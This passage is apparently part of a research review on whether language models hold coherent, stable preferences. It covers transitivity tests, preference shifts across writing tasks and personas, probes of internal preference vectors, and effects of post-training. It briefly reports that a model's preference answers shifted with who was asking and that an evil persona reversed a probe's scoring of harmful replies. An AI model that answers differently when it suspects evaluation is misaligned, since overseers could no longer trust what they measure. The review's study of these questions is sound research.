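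A constant preference for the first option can't explain the reversals either. It may change the step at which a model switches to the ladder's version, but it can't make a better version lose to an alternative that a worse version beat. The reversals more likely come from wording, since each version is a different sentence and some phrase in it may help or hurt it against a particular alternative. Such an effect recurs whenever someone repeats the question, so it isn't sampling noise, but it doesn't necessarily reflect a value.

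*Incoherent Values?* describes two checks for sampling noise. The first simulates each curve 2,000 times from its observed win rates and treats the reversals as possible noise if at least half of the simulated curves never fall. This threshold is too high for curves with middling win rates. The evenly rising curve above has no reversals, yet only about 19 per cent of its simulated curves would never fall. The second check counts a reversal only if the 95 per cent confidence intervals of two neighbouring steps do not overlap. In the middle of the range, that requires a drop from about 15 wins in 20 to 6. The paper's tables give no results for either check, so it is unclear how many of the failures are noise.

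The researchers also argue against noise because they think it would have affected all subjects equally. Without reasoning, strict monotonicity averaged 68 per cent for outcomes about life and species but only 38 per cent for personal freedom. However, noise breaks curves with middling win rates much more often than curves near 0 or 1, so it could also produce differences between subjects. The two averages are also based on only four and three ladders, respectively.

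### Reasoning and post-training

Six models took the test both with and without written reasoning.

| Model | Strict monotonicity without reasoning | With reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 Nano | 25.3% | 58.2% |
| GPT-5.4 Mini | 54.1% | 74.3% |
| GPT-5.4 | 41.3% | 58.6% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 76.0% | 80.1% |
| Nemotron 3 Super | 71.9% | 74.0% |
| GLM-4.5 Hybrid | 79.5% | 70.7% |

Reasoning raised the score in five of the six cases, most where the score had been lowest. Model size mattered less. GPT-5.4 Mini scored higher than the larger GPT-5.4 both with and without reasoning, and the small Llama 3.1 8B narrowly beat GPT-5.4 without reasoning. This is evidence against a simple trend towards coherence in larger models, although Mazeika and colleagues measured coherence differently.

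Post-training seems to make a bigger difference, since GLM-4.5 Hybrid scored far higher than GLM-4.5 Base even without reasoning. However, the researchers scored the base model from the probabilities it assigned to the letters, whereas the other models wrote their answers. If they used those probabilities directly, exact ties would have been rare, so the base model would often have failed on flat stretches where the hybrid passes. The paper also gives conflicting accounts of the base model's errors. An appendix calls its trend strong but in the wrong direction, yet a test for rising trends was significant in 87.4 per cent of its curves.

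The researchers take the base model's score as strong support for the view that a base model is a mixture of many personas, from which post-training selects. But such a mixture need not produce falling curves. If every persona prefers the better version of each outcome, any persona that prefers ordinary happiness to saving the alligator will also prefer intense happiness, so the share of answers favouring happiness cannot fall as the happiness gets more intense. It can fall only if some personas prefer a worse version to a better one, or if the wording of a version changes which personas answer. Comparing the versions within each ladder directly would show whether the personas agree on the order, but the researchers have not yet done this with the base model.

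### One noisy ranking or several rankings

Mixtures of rankings can produce a different kind of inconsistency. Suppose a model follows the ranking A, B, C in 60 per cent of its answers and C, A, B in the other 40 per cent. Both rankings put A above B, so A always beats B, but A and B each beat C only 60 per cent of the time. Strong stochastic transitivity requires A to beat C at least as often as A beats B, so here A would have to beat C every time. The choices fall short of this by 40 percentage points, even though every answer comes from a proper ranking.

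Chawla, Thompson and Young (2026), in *Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences*, looked for this pattern in seven open-weight models. The models compared pairs from 50 items in each of four tasks, choosing the funnier joke, the person a runaway car should hit, the city with more inhabitants, or the isotope with the longer half-life. Each pair appeared in both orders and in four wordings, and the models answered each version repeatedly.

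Let p(i, j) be the share of answers that choose i over j. Chawla and colleagues rank the items by their average win rate against all the others and take every triple i, j, k in that order. Their deficit is the average over all triples of

max( max(p(i, j), p(j, k)) − p(i, k), 0 ).

In the example, the triple A, B, C contributes 0.4, assuming the items keep that order when ranked by average win rate across all 50 items. With only these three items, C would have a higher average win rate than B (0.4 against 0.3), so the formula would order the triple as A, C, B and miss the violation.

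Sampling noise also produces some deficit. To estimate how much, Chawla and colleagues fit a curve that predicts the probability of choosing i over j from the difference between the two options' average win rates. The curve can have any shape, but it must never fall, and it must equal one half when the win rates are equal. They then simulate 1,000 sets of answers from the curve and compute the deficit in each. If the real deficit is larger than almost all of the simulated ones, this kind of noise is unlikely to explain it.

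In nearly every case, the real deficit was significantly larger. It remained so when Chawla and colleagues analysed each wording and order separately, so pooling different prompts had not created it. For instance, GPT-OSS 20B chose to sacrifice a male athlete rather than a male executive, and the executive rather than an old woman, but strongly preferred to sacrifice the old woman rather than the athlete. The excess varied widely, with a median across wordings and orders of 0.0002 for Qwen 3.6 35B on city populations and 0.0924 for OLMo 3 7B on the car dilemmas.

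This result rules out a single ranking only if the noise is equally large for every item. Thurstone's model with unequal variances can violate strong stochastic transitivity, although Chawla and colleagues write that all random utility models satisfy it. Suppose A, B and C have average scores of 26, 25 and 0, with standard deviations of 0.1, 0.1 and 100. A then beats B practically every time, while both beat C about 60 per cent of the time, as in the example with two rankings. Mazeika and colleagues gave each outcome its own variance, so the test doesn't refute their model.

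### Counting the rankings

Chawla and colleagues next fitted a mixture of up to five Bradley-Terry rankings, which they call components. Component k supplies a share πₖ of the answers and gives item i the score θᵢₖ. Within that component, the model answers at random with probability αₖ and otherwise follows the scores:

P(i over j) = Σₖ πₖ × [αₖ/2 + (1 − αₖ) / (1 + exp(−(θᵢₖ − θⱼₖ)))].

They report an effective number of components, which counts rare ones less. It is 1 when one component supplies all the answers, 2 when two supply half each, and 1.96 when two split them 60 to 40.

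| | Car dilemmas | Jokes | City populations | Half-lives |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 14B | 4.89 | 1.64† | 2.99 | 4.08 |
| GPT-OSS 20B | 3.86 | 2.00 | 2.18 | 1.99 |
| Gemma 3 12B | 1.93 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Gemma 4 31B | 1.00 | 3.12 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| OLMo 3 7B | 2.43 | 3.49† | 4.86 | 1.00 |
| Qwen 2.5 14B | 2.81† | 1.88 | 3.03 | 4.48 |
| Qwen 3.6 35B | 2.85 | 1.00 | 1.11 | 2.97† |
| Humans | 2.57 | – | – | – |

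The daggers mark four fits that failed the convergence checks, so their counts are unreliable. Counts close to 5 also need caution. When Chawla and colleagues tested their method on artificial data, it recovered up to four components well but did worse with five, and it cannot find more than five.

The human figure has a different meaning from the others because it comes from the answers of many people, who may each have had one stable ranking. The largest human component, with 59 per cent of the weight, tended to protect children and pregnant women. Another, with 26 per cent, protected doctors, executives and other people of high status who were obeying the law. Gemma 4 31B's single ranking was similar to the largest human component (rank correlation 0.68).

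Chawla and colleagues also predicted the answers to pairs they had left out of the fit. In most cases, the mixture did at least as well as a single Bradley-Terry ranking, with the largest gains on the car dilemmas and half-lives. But they did not compare the mixture with a single ranking in which some items are noisier than others. They acknowledge that correlated noise could also look like several components.

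These explanations are hard to separate because each answer is sampled separately and the data don't include which component produced it. The fit uses only how often each item beat each of the others. It also pools the four prompt wordings, two of which gave the model a role, such as professional comedian in the joke task. If a model had one ranking with the role and another without it, the fit could have two components even if the model's ranking never changed under a fixed prompt.

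The number of components also does not rise and fall with the inconsistencies it is supposed to explain. On half-lives, Gemma 3 12B has one component and a median excess deficit of 0.0414, while GPT-OSS 20B has two components and a median excess deficit of 0.0192. Something other than a mixture of rankings must account for at least some of the violations.

### Several rankings of cities

Rival values within one model may not explain all the components. Chawla and colleagues compare a model to a parliament and suggest that it may have absorbed incompatible values from the many people who wrote its training text. This explanation fits the car dilemmas better than the city populations, where every question has one right answer. But among the fits that converged, 7 of 13 on factual tasks had an effective count well above 1, compared with 8 of 11 on jokes and car dilemmas.

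The factual components reflect mistakes about specific cities. Denver is the 19th largest city in the United States, but two of DeepSeek-R1 14B's components, which together supply about 41 per cent of its answers, rank it third among the 50 cities, and the largest component ranks it 41st. Qwen 2.5 14B misranks Louisville in a similar way. Chawla and colleagues call this "structured confusion" and contrast it with the plural values they see in the car dilemmas.

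The statistical model can't distinguish confusion from plural values, because it receives only win rates. A model that sometimes answers about the city of Denver and sometimes about its metropolitan area could produce two components without having two opinions. Similarly, if a model only sometimes took a red pedestrian signal to mean that the person is breaking the law, its moral ranking would appear to split in two, though only its understanding of the question had changed.

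Researchers could test whether the components represent values by predicting new choices. If one component really represents protecting the vulnerable, answers that follow it should also favour children over executives in a dilemma about hospital beds, and the model's written reasoning should mention vulnerability more often. Chawla and colleagues suggest examining the reasoning or the network's internal activity, but leave this to later work.

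### Prices on someone else's behalf

Many applications use a language model to infer what a user wants. A travel assistant might receive a short description of someone's priorities, estimate how much that person would pay for various flights, and choose one. *LLM-Derived Preference Judgments Are Not Self-Consistent* (Ford, Bahk and colleagues, 2026) tests whether such estimates are consistent with one another.

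They asked the model for the most the user would pay for a single item, and for how much the price of a second offer would have to change to make the user indifferent between it and a first offer. Suppose the model estimates that the user would pay at most $400 for one flight and $460 for another, and the airlines charge $350 and $380. The user would gain $50 from the first flight and $80 from the second, so the second could cost $30 more before the user became indifferent. If the model answers $10 when asked for this price change directly, no pair of values for the flights fits all three answers. The best compromise misses each by about $6.67.

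Ford and colleagues tested six models on flights, apartments and hotels, with three descriptions of a user in each domain. They asked every question 15 times and fitted item values to the average answers. More repetitions reduce the noise in those averages but don't remove any persistent inconsistency between them. To test whether noise alone could explain the misfit, they simulated a consistent model whose answers varied around their averages as much as the real ones did, and checked whether the real misfit was larger than the simulated one.

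For five of the models, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8, the misfit was significantly larger in all nine combinations of domain and description. For Qwen 3.6 27B, it was significantly larger in four. The typical error was 1.6 to 6.1 per cent of the price for flights and apartments but 18.9 to 44.9 per cent for hotels. Qwen had the largest hotel error, so its fewer rejections probably reflect noisier answers rather than more consistent ones.

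The clearest disagreement was between the two kinds of question, which produced significantly different values in 41.7 to 87.5 per cent of comparisons, depending on the model. In 2.1 to 12.5 per cent, the answers clearly favoured opposite offers, so an assistant would have recommended a different flight, apartment or hotel depending on how its designer had phrased the question. This resembles the human experiments in which people chose one bet but put a higher price on the other. Splitting a comparison into two smaller ones and adding up the answers also gave inconsistent results, but the frequency varied more between models.

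Part of the misfit may come from Ford and colleagues' assumption that the benefit of an offer is the item's value minus its price. This assumption fails if the user has a fixed budget. A traveller with $300 to spend might greatly prefer a five-star hotel to a cheap one and still be unable to pay $500 more for it. A model that took the budget into account could give answers that no fixed set of dollar values fits.

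The study shows that a model can estimate another person's preferences inconsistently, which is different from having inconsistent preferences of its own. An estate agent may value flats inconsistently for her clients and still know which one she would buy herself. A model with no preferences could also estimate a user's with perfect consistency. The users in this study were one- or two-sentence descriptions, and Ford and colleagues put neither question to real people, who might contradict themselves in the same places.

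## Do a language model's preferences survive a change of task or persona?

In *LLMs Contain Multitudes*, Trhlik, O'Flynn and colleagues (2026) tested whether models make the same choices in different tasks. People seldom ask a language model which of two countries has the better vibes, but they may well ask it to write a script about a holiday destination, which requires it to pick a country. Earlier checks, including those of Mazeika and colleagues, had mostly varied things that shouldn't matter, such as phrasing, option order or unrelated text before the question.

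### Five writing tasks

Trhlik and colleagues put each question to a model in five contexts. In the "neutral" context, the model received only the question. In the others, it was writing a news article, a Reddit post, a school essay or a video blog script. The researchers stated the task in one line before the question and, in another line after the options, told the model to reason within that task. The model then wrote a few hundred words of reasoning and chose A or B. They never assigned the model a persona, although the video script comes close, because the model has to write in the first person as the user. Five models made a total of over 1.2 million choices.

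The first experiment used 15 countries and six questions. Four were subjective: which country has better vibes, more beautiful people, cooler people or a more interesting culture. The other two, about democracy and life expectancy, have more or less factual answers. The models compared every pair of countries 20 times in each order. For each question, the researchers tested whether each pair of contexts produced different winners, for a total of 60 tests per model.

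For Llama 3.3 70B, 22 of the 60 comparisons between tasks (37 per cent) showed a significant difference, too many to plausibly be due to chance. When the researchers kept the task and paraphrased the question, 3 of 30 comparisons did (10 per cent), a result that would come up by chance about one time in five if the comparisons were independent. When they changed only the temperature, 8 of 150 did (5 per cent). A test at this threshold gives a false positive up to 5 per cent of the time, so temperature had no detectable effect.

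These percentages count detectable differences, which may be small. The gap between the average ranks of richer countries (the "Global North") and poorer ones (the "Global South") gives one measure of their size. It changed by an average of 1.9 places between contexts for the subjective questions and 0.4 for the factual ones. Relative to their own averages across contexts, all five models favoured the South when writing video scripts and the North when given only the question. An earlier audit by Kerche, Zook and Graham found that GPT-4o mini systematically favoured the North, but it used only bare questions, so it may have measured the model close to one end of its range.

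Claude Sonnet 4.6 gave significantly different answers to factual questions about a country's life expectancy in 6 of 10 comparisons, even though the correct answer is the same in a school essay and on Reddit. A change of task can therefore alter a model's answers when no preference is at stake, perhaps by changing which facts it recalls or how carefully it reasons. Some of the changes on the subjective questions may have the same cause, rather than a change in preferences.

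### Stable overall, unstable close up

In their second experiment, Trhlik and colleagues used 50 outcomes like those Mazeika and colleagues had used. The outcomes concerned human lives, money, animals, the powers of AI systems, world events such as nuclear war, and the model's own fate. The language models compared all 1,225 pairs in each context, and the researchers fitted a separate Thurstone model to the answers from each context.

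The resulting rankings had an average correlation of 0.96 between contexts, which sounds like near-perfect stability. Yet 60.8 per cent of the outcomes changed rank significantly between at least two contexts. Both figures are correct, and the formula for the rank correlation shows how they fit together. If d is the number of places an outcome moves between two rankings of n outcomes, then

ρ = 1 − 6 Σd² / (n(n² − 1)).

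Two rankings of 50 outcomes can have a correlation of 0.96 even if every outcome moves four places. The average move in the experiment was about 2.5 places. A move of that size doesn't bring nuclear war close to a cure for Alzheimer's disease, but it easily reverses two outcomes that were close together. If the utilities roughly follow a bell curve, a correlation of 0.96 means that about 9 per cent of all pairs change order.

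The 60.8 per cent is high partly because an outcome counted if its rank changed significantly between any two of the five contexts, which gave it ten chances to do so. Between any given two contexts, an average of 21.9 per cent of outcomes changed rank significantly. Outcomes that changed at all therefore did so in an average of 3.6 of their ten comparisons. An outcome that moved in only one context would differ in four of the ten, so the figures are compatible with most outcomes moving in only one context. Reddit posts disrupted the rankings most, and comparisons involving them showed moves 39 per cent larger than the rest.

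The correlations were lower within some kinds of outcome. Fourteen outcomes were about human lives, and each combined one of seven regions of the world with either one death averted or one year of life added. For these, the correlation between the two least similar contexts averaged 0.71 across models and was only 0.42 for Qwen3 30B. Some drop is inevitable because outcomes of the same kind have similar utilities, so small shifts can reorder them. But the claim that a model values people in one country above those in another rests on these comparisons. Compared with a separate ranking for each context, a single ranking would do well on choices between a life and a hundred dollars but much worse on choices between lives in different regions.

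| Model | Significant country comparisons, out of 60 | Outcomes that changed rank | Average move, in places | Median variation in exchange rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 15 | 44% | 2.7 | 1.69× |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 22 | 60% | 1.5 | 2.15× |
| Qwen3 30B | 21 | 70% | 3.0 | 2.33× |
| Mistral Small 4 | 20 | 60% | 2.9 | 2.49× |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 33 | 70% | 2.6 | 3.68× |

Trhlik and colleagues conclude that sensitivity to context seems to increase with capability, with Claude Sonnet 4.6 the most sensitive model and Llama 3.1 8B the least. The average moves don't clearly support this, since they were 2.6 places for Claude and 2.7 for Llama. However, 33 per cent of Claude's moves were significant, compared with 12 per cent of Llama's. If Llama answers more erratically, more of its movement is noise, and the test will miss more of its real shifts. Capable models may respond more to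 the task, or they may just respond more consistently, which would make a shift of the same size easier to detect.

### Exchange rates and the zero point

Exchange rates between outcomes varied more across contexts than the rankings did. Trhlik and colleagues define the exchange rate between outcomes A and B as the absolute ratio of the outcomes' utilities, |μ_A/μ_B|, and compare its largest and smallest values over the five contexts. The largest was 2.47 times the smallest for the median pair of outcomes, and more than about 22 times the smallest for one pair in ten.

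A ratio of utilities requires a zero point, which choices between outcomes don't supply. The researchers gave the outcome "no change" a utility of 0 in every context. This is a natural convention, but it makes the ratio unstable for any outcome with a utility near 0. If B's utility falls from 0.2 to 0.1 while A's stays at 2, the exchange rate doubles from 10 to 20, although the model's behaviour has hardly changed. A fall of 0.1 from a utility of 2 would change the rate by only about 5 per cent. The extreme ratios probably come mostly from outcomes near zero.

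A shift in the value of "no change" also affects every other ratio. Suppose A is worth 3 and B is worth 1 in the neutral context. In a Reddit post, the model picks "no change" more often, so its value rises by 0.5 relative to all the other outcomes. Because the researchers fix "no change" at zero, A falls to 2.5 and B to 0.5. Their exchange rate rises from 3 to 5, even though the model chooses between A and B exactly as before.

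The ratios between human lives and a gain of $1 million or $100 million should be less affected by this problem, since a model is unlikely to rate such gains as barely better than nothing. Their median variation was smaller but still considerable, at 1.89-fold. Trhlik and colleagues conclude that the monetary equivalent of a life can nearly double, but this follows only if doubling the money doubles its utility. In the curves that Mazeika and colleagues fitted, utility rises much more slowly than that. For the same reason, a utility ratio of 2 between a Japanese life and an American one doesn't mean that the model would trade two American lives for one Japanese life.

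Changes in order are easier to interpret because they don't depend on a zero point. When writing a school essay, Claude Sonnet 4.6 ranked preventing an AI from modifying itself above preventing a single death in six of the seven regions. It did so for two regions when writing a video script, and for none in the other three contexts.

### A changed preference or a changed guess?

A speechwriter who praises low taxes for one client and public spending for another hasn't changed her own politics. A language model writing a Reddit post may likewise choose what it predicts the user or the readers want. Trhlik and colleagues acknowledge they can't distinguish a change in the model's preferences from a change in its prediction of what the user expects. They add that their finding holds either way, which is true if the finding is that the model's choices vary with the task, but that wouldn't show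 whether an underlying ranking varies.

In one of their results, Claude Sonnet 4.6 ranked debts higher when it was writing for Reddit. The model may have become less averse to debt, but a debt may also make a better story than a windfall, and the prompt had told the model to reason within the writing task. To separate the two explanations, researchers could ask in the same prompt which outcome would suit the post and which one the model would bring about if it could. If only the first answer changed between tasks, the model would have adapted its writing without changing its preferences.

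Who is asking also seems to matter. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos Preview includes a pre-release test of the model's preferences. Trhlik and colleagues report that the model's choices between two options in this test shifted substantially with who asked and how, though they note that the test covered a single family of models and a narrow scenario about the model's own welfare. The same two explanations apply here. A model may express different preferences to a researcher and to an ordinary user because it predicts that they want different answers.

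### Money sooner or later

A model can answer a question consistently until the question gains a relevant detail. Rios-Sialer, Darveshi and colleagues (2026), in *Temporal Preference Concepts and their Functions in a Large Language Model*, gave 30 models 960 versions of a choice between $20,000 in six months and $100,000, $300,000 or $500,000 in ten years. Some versions set a deadline for the money to arrive. When the deadline was one to five years away, only the six-month offer could meet it, so a model that understood the request should always have taken that offer.

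The study concentrates on the small model Qwen3 4B. Without a deadline, the model consistently preferred one of the two offers, even when they swapped places. With a deadline of one to five years, it chose the ten-year offer 47 to 53 per cent of the time, although the money would arrive too late. The model was mostly following the order of the options rather than guessing at random. Both behaviours give a rate of about half when each offer comes first equally often. The size of the reward and the labels on the options made almost no difference.

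Qwen3 4B would therefore have passed a position-bias check that used only the version without a deadline. Passing such a check in one context is weak evidence that the bias is absent in another.

The best models (Gemini 2.5 Pro, GPT-5.4, o3 and the Claude models) did much better, choosing the offer that could meet the deadline in 95 to 100 per cent of cases, but the smaller Claude models did so using a simple two-way rule that broke down at longer horizons. The weaker models probably failed because of poor reasoning. If a model offers $300,000 in ten years to someone who needs money in three, it has failed to account for the deadline, and we can't conclude that it has become more patient.

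Rios-Sialer and colleagues also used a standard questionnaire with 27 choices between a smaller sum now and a larger one later. Its scoring assumes that people value a delayed sum at

amount / (1 + k × delay in days),

so a larger k means more impatience. People in comparison groups have a k of about 0.013 and would value $100 in 100 days at about $43. The language models had values below 0.005, and with a k of 0.003 the same promise would be worth $77. The effect of letting a model reason before it answered depended on the model, since Qwen's 4B version became less patient and its 8B version more patient.

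### Short answers and long ones

The length of an answer can also affect which values a model appears to hold. Nair and Wang (2026), in *Do Language Models Think Consistently?*, gave models 1,360 everyday dilemmas. In one, Emma has a terminal illness and must decide whether to announce it on social media. For the short answer, the model only chose what she should do. The dataset lists the values behind each option, such as honesty and courage for telling people and privacy for keeping quiet. Nair and Wang treated each dilemma as a match between two teams of values, with the model's choice deciding the winner, and rated all 301 values with an algorithm designed to rank players in online team games.

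For the long version, the model had to write 5, 10 or 20 arguments, starting with those for its most important values. GPT-4o identified the values in each argument. A value scored high if it tended to appear early.

Scores from short answers correlated only weakly with scores from long ones in all five model families, which had 7 to 9 billion parameters. Post-training improved the correlation slightly. Scores from long answers of different lengths also disagreed, although lists of 10 and 20 arguments agreed better with each other than either did with lists of 5. Long answers were generally less consistent on 63 questions about public issues, such as crime and automation, than on everyday dilemmas. A limited check on two models with about 70 billion parameters found even lower correlations between short and long answers.

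Two features of the method could produce low correlations even if the models' values were stable. First, the measurements are noisy. When a model wrote its ten arguments repeatedly, the value scores from different attempts only partly agreed. If scores from repeated long answers correlate at 0.3 and those from repeated short answers at 0.8, the long and short scores would be expected to correlate at only √(0.3 × 0.8), or 0.49, even if both measured the same values. Second, a choice and a list of arguments measure different things. A model might advise Emma to tell people for the sake of honesty, but begin its answer with the support she would get from friends because that is a more persuasive opening. People who chose one bet and priced the other higher were also doing two different things, but standard choice theory implies that those two answers should agree.

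### One direction for many personas

Asking a model to play another character is a bigger change than giving it a writing task, so we would expect its choices to change. Trhlik and colleagues cite several earlier studies, including Kovač and colleagues' *Stick to Your Role!* (2024), as evidence that an assigned persona reliably shifts the values a model expresses. An assigned role can also make the model's choices less consistent within that role. Even so, something inside the network may stay the same when the persona changes.

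Gilg, Beckmann and colleagues (2026), in *Probing Persona-Dependent Preferences in Language Models*, looked for it in two models, Google's Gemma 3 27B and Alibaba's Qwen 3.5 122B. They began with revealed preferences. The model received two tasks, such as a mathematics problem and a request for a story, and chose which one to carry out. From many such choices among 6,000 tasks, the researchers fitted a utility for each task. They then recorded the network's internal activity at the end of each task's text. This activity is a long list of numbers x, and a linear probe turns it into a predicted utility:

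μ̂ = w·x + b.

Fitting the probe means finding the weights w and the constant b that best predict the utilities. Gilg and colleagues call w the preference vector. On tasks not used in the fitting, the predictions correlated with the measured utilities at 0.87 for Gemma and 0.94 for Qwen. When the researchers fitted the probe on 13 of the 14 topics and tested it on the remaining one, the correlations were still 0.83 for Gemma and 0.87 for Qwen.

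A probe could predict a model's choices just by recognising what a task is about, since a model that likes mathematics will choose most mathematics problems. So the researchers checked whether the probe's scores changed when the task stayed the same and the preference changed. When a prompt told a model "you adore cheese" or the opposite, the model chose tasks about cheese more or less often, and the probe's scores for those tasks moved accordingly (correlation 0.95). Another test compared replies to 500 harmful requests with replies to harmless requests on the same topics. With no persona prompt, the probe on Gemma scored the harmful replies an average of 4.52 points lower than the harmless ones. When a prompt gave Gemma an evil persona, it scored them an average of 1.15 points higher. A similar probe on a separate network that only encodes text still scored the harmful replies lower under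 the evil persona, so the wording alone doesn't easily explain the reversal. In Qwen, the evil persona shrank the gap but didn't reverse it.

To test whether the vector also affects choices, Gilg and colleagues added a small multiple of it to Gemma's activity at the words of one task and subtracted it at the words of the other. At the strongest setting they report, this raised the probability of choosing the first task to about 99 per cent, and reversing the signs lowered it to about 1 per cent. A random vector of the same size had no effect. The same method produced no comparable change in Qwen.

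The researchers had fitted the probe only to choices that Gemma made as the default assistant. They then tested it on six other personas whose preferences differed widely, including a mathematician, a power-hungry strategist and the evil persona. For all six, the probe predicted the persona's utilities better than the assistant's own utilities did, which suggests that it captured more than the assistant's tastes. The evil persona's utilities had a correlation of 0.24 with the probe's predictions, compared with −0.15 with the assistant's utilities.

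The probe predicts the evil persona's utilities poorly, since a correlation of 0.24 accounts for only about 6 per cent of their variation. The evidence from changing the network's activity is stronger. The assistant's vector moved the choices of all six personas, from about 5 per cent to about 95 per cent on average. It could even make the evil persona choose a benign task over a harmful one. This counts against the suggestion that the vector merely makes Gemma follow its persona prompt more closely, although Gilg and colleagues don't rule out that it works by making one task more salient.

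The personas rank tasks differently but seem to share part of a mechanism for evaluating them. The weights w can stay the same because the activity x depends on both the persona and the task. A request for a scam email might produce activity that scores −2 when Gemma is the assistant and +1 when it is the evil persona. This resembles the rule that Dietrich and List describe, in which the context determines which properties of an option count, and preferences change as a result.

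It is uncertain how general the shared mechanism is. In Llama 3.1 8B, a probe fitted to the standard model also predicted the preferences of eleven versions whose characters came from further training rather than a prompt. But there was almost no transfer of probes in either direction between the standard Qwen 3.5 122B and a version trained to be sadistic. Gilg and colleagues suggest that a smaller model may have to compress all its personas' preferences into one format, while a larger one has room to keep them separate.

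### One character selected from many

A network trained to predict text must be able to continue the words of many kinds of people, such as nurses, swindlers and poets. In 2026, Sam Marks, Jack Lindsey and Christopher Olah of Anthropic used the name "persona selection model" for the view that a base model can therefore produce many characters, and that post-training selects one of them, the helpful assistant, as the default. On this view, the preferences that researchers measure belong to the assistant character, and it would make little sense to ask what the network itself prefers.

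On a rival view, a single underlying agent with its own preferences plays every persona. If so, probes fitted to several personas might converge on preferences common to all the personas. Gilg and colleagues found no clear sign of this. Their result is weak evidence against an underlying agent, since its preferences might concern things that never came up in choices between everyday tasks.

The selection view is consistent with both the stability and the instability in these experiments. An assistant with a definite character should keep its broad ranking from one writing task to another, while a Reddit post may shift the network partway towards the kind of person who writes on Reddit. Trhlik and colleagues similarly attribute the effects of context to the varied texts used in pretraining. They argue that post-training is a less likely cause because the effects appear in models from three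 countries and with two architectures. But companies in different countries use similar post-training methods, so a better test would compare base models with the assistants made from them. The base model's irregular choices on the ladders of outcomes are also inconclusive, because they could have a cause other than a mixture of characters.

Combining the two kinds of experiment might distinguish a change of character from a prediction about the audience. Researchers could fit a probe to Gemma's choices as the default assistant, then read the probe's scores while Gemma writes the news article, the essay and the Reddit post. If the scores for the outcomes change along with the choices, Gemma is evaluating the outcomes differently in each task. If only the choices change, Gemma is more likely to be writing what it predicts Reddit readers will enjoy.

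## What does further training do to a model's preferences?

Further training affects every later conversation with a language model, unlike a new task or persona in the prompt. Post-training may make a model's choices more orderly, as the comparison between GLM-4.5 Base and GLM-4.5 Hybrid suggested, but orderliness doesn't determine which option the model ranks highest. That depends on the data, the training method and what the model learned earlier.

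### Four training methods

Supervised fine-tuning trains a model on prompts with finished answers and makes those answers more probable. For each example it reduces the loss −ln π(y | x), where π(y | x) is the probability the model assigns to answer y after prompt x. If a question about immigration appears many times in the data and 70 per cent of the answers are "yes", the average loss on that question is smallest when the model gives "yes" a probability of 0.7, whatever it favoured before.

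Proximal policy optimization (PPO) trains a model on scores instead of finished answers. *Large Language Models* (2026), an overview for engineers, describes its use in InstructGPT, a forerunner of ChatGPT. People ranked answers to the same prompt, and a separate network, the reward model, learned to predict their rankings. The language model then wrote new answers, the reward model scored them, and PPO made high-scoring answers more probable. Engineers usually add a penalty for moving away from the starting model.

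Direct preference optimization (DPO) does without the reward model. It takes pairs of answers, one chosen and one rejected, and gives each answer the score

s(y) = β ln( π(y | x) / π₀(y | x) ),

where π₀ is a frozen copy of the starting model and β is a positive constant. An answer's score is positive if the model now finds it more probable than the copy does. DPO puts the two scores into the Bradley-Terry formula and adjusts the model until the formula predicts the choices in the data.

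In group relative policy optimization (GRPO), the model writes several answers to one prompt. The program scores each answer, subtracts the group's average score and divides by the group's standard deviation. If two of eight answers score 1 and the others score 0, the adjusted scores are 1.73 for the two and −0.58 for the other six. Training then makes the two more probable and the six less probable. If all eight score the same, the model learns nothing from that prompt.

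### When models acquire their stances

Bhatia, Nayak and colleagues (2025), in *Value Drifts*, followed four base models from the Llama 3 and Qwen 3 families through post-training. They selected 550 questions from prompts by people in 75 countries, with 50 on each of 11 topics such as abortion and immigration. At regular points in training, each model answered every question five times. GPT-4o then estimated how likely each answer was to support, oppose or stay neutral on the topic, and the team averaged these estimates to get the model's stance. Two of the researchers checked a sample of 100 classifications and agreed with 92 per cent.

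Supervised fine-tuning changed stances early, and the direction depended on the dataset. When Llama 3 3B was trained on WildChat, a collection of real conversations with chatbots, its probability of giving a neutral answer on immigration rose by 0.38. Most of that change came in the first 9 per cent of training. With Alpaca, a set of artificial tasks and answers, the probability of a neutral answer rose by only 0.01 and that of a supportive answer by 0.15. The datasets had similar leanings, as 72.3 per cent of the WildChat examples related to the 11 topics were neutral and 67 per cent of the Alpaca ones were supportive.

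Developers use both datasets to teach models to follow instructions, not to teach them political opinions. The rise in neutrality may also reflect a change in how the models answer more than a change in what they prefer. The chatbot answers in WildChat came from GPT-3.5, which tended to avoid taking sides. A model that learns to do the same could still rank immigration policies as it did before.

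Bhatia and colleagues then trained the models on two popular sets of comparisons, using PPO, DPO and SimPO, a method like DPO that needs no frozen copy. They conclude that this stage changed stances little or not at all. It usually did change them less than the earlier stage had, and their conclusion is roughly right for abortion, where no stance moved by more than 0.13 in their tabulated results. But support for action on climate change rose by 0.20 under PPO and 0.27 under SimPO, which is more than Alpaca had raised support for immigration.

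Preference training had less effect because the chosen and rejected answers in these datasets mostly take the same stance and differ in length, tone or style. If both answers support immigration and people chose the clearer one, the comparison teaches the model to be clearer but contains no information about whether an answer opposing immigration would have been better.

To test this explanation, Bhatia and colleagues had another model write one supporting and one opposing answer to each of 9,453 prompts. When the supporting answer was always the chosen one in the training data, DPO raised Llama 3 3B's support for immigration by 0.53, SimPO raised it by 0.15, and PPO left it unchanged. When the opposing answer was always chosen, DPO moved the model only partway toward opposition, which didn't become its dominant stance.

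PPO's result depends on the penalty for moving away from the starting model. When Bhatia and colleagues weakened the penalty, stances moved more, so the stability they found under PPO came partly from a setting the engineers had chosen. Training on the same comparisons with another method could produce a very different model.

### Eleven mixtures of opinion

Real training data seldom represent only one side. In *How Does Post-Training Shape LLM Value Preferences?*, Liu, Xu and colleagues (2026) varied the balance between two groups' answers. They chose 200 American opinion-survey questions on which most Democrats and most Republicans gave answers on opposite sides of the scale. They reworded half in 25 ways each to make a training set of 2,500 examples, and kept the other half for testing. The training set had eleven versions, in which the share p of examples with the Democratic answer rose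 from 0 to 100 per cent in steps of ten. They did the same for two levels of education and for evangelical Protestants against everyone else.

Three base models with 7 or 8 billion parameters went through five training paths: supervised fine-tuning alone, or followed by DPO, by GRPO, or by both in either order. Unless the researchers were testing earlier preferences, they used balanced data for every stage before the last. To measure the result, let n₁ be the number of questions on which the model gives the Democratic majority's answer, and n₂ the number on which it gives the Republican majority's. The agreement score is

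Agr(p) = n₁ / (n₁ + n₂),

and the amplification is

Amp(p) = Agr(p) − p if p > 0.5, and p − Agr(p) if p < 0.5.

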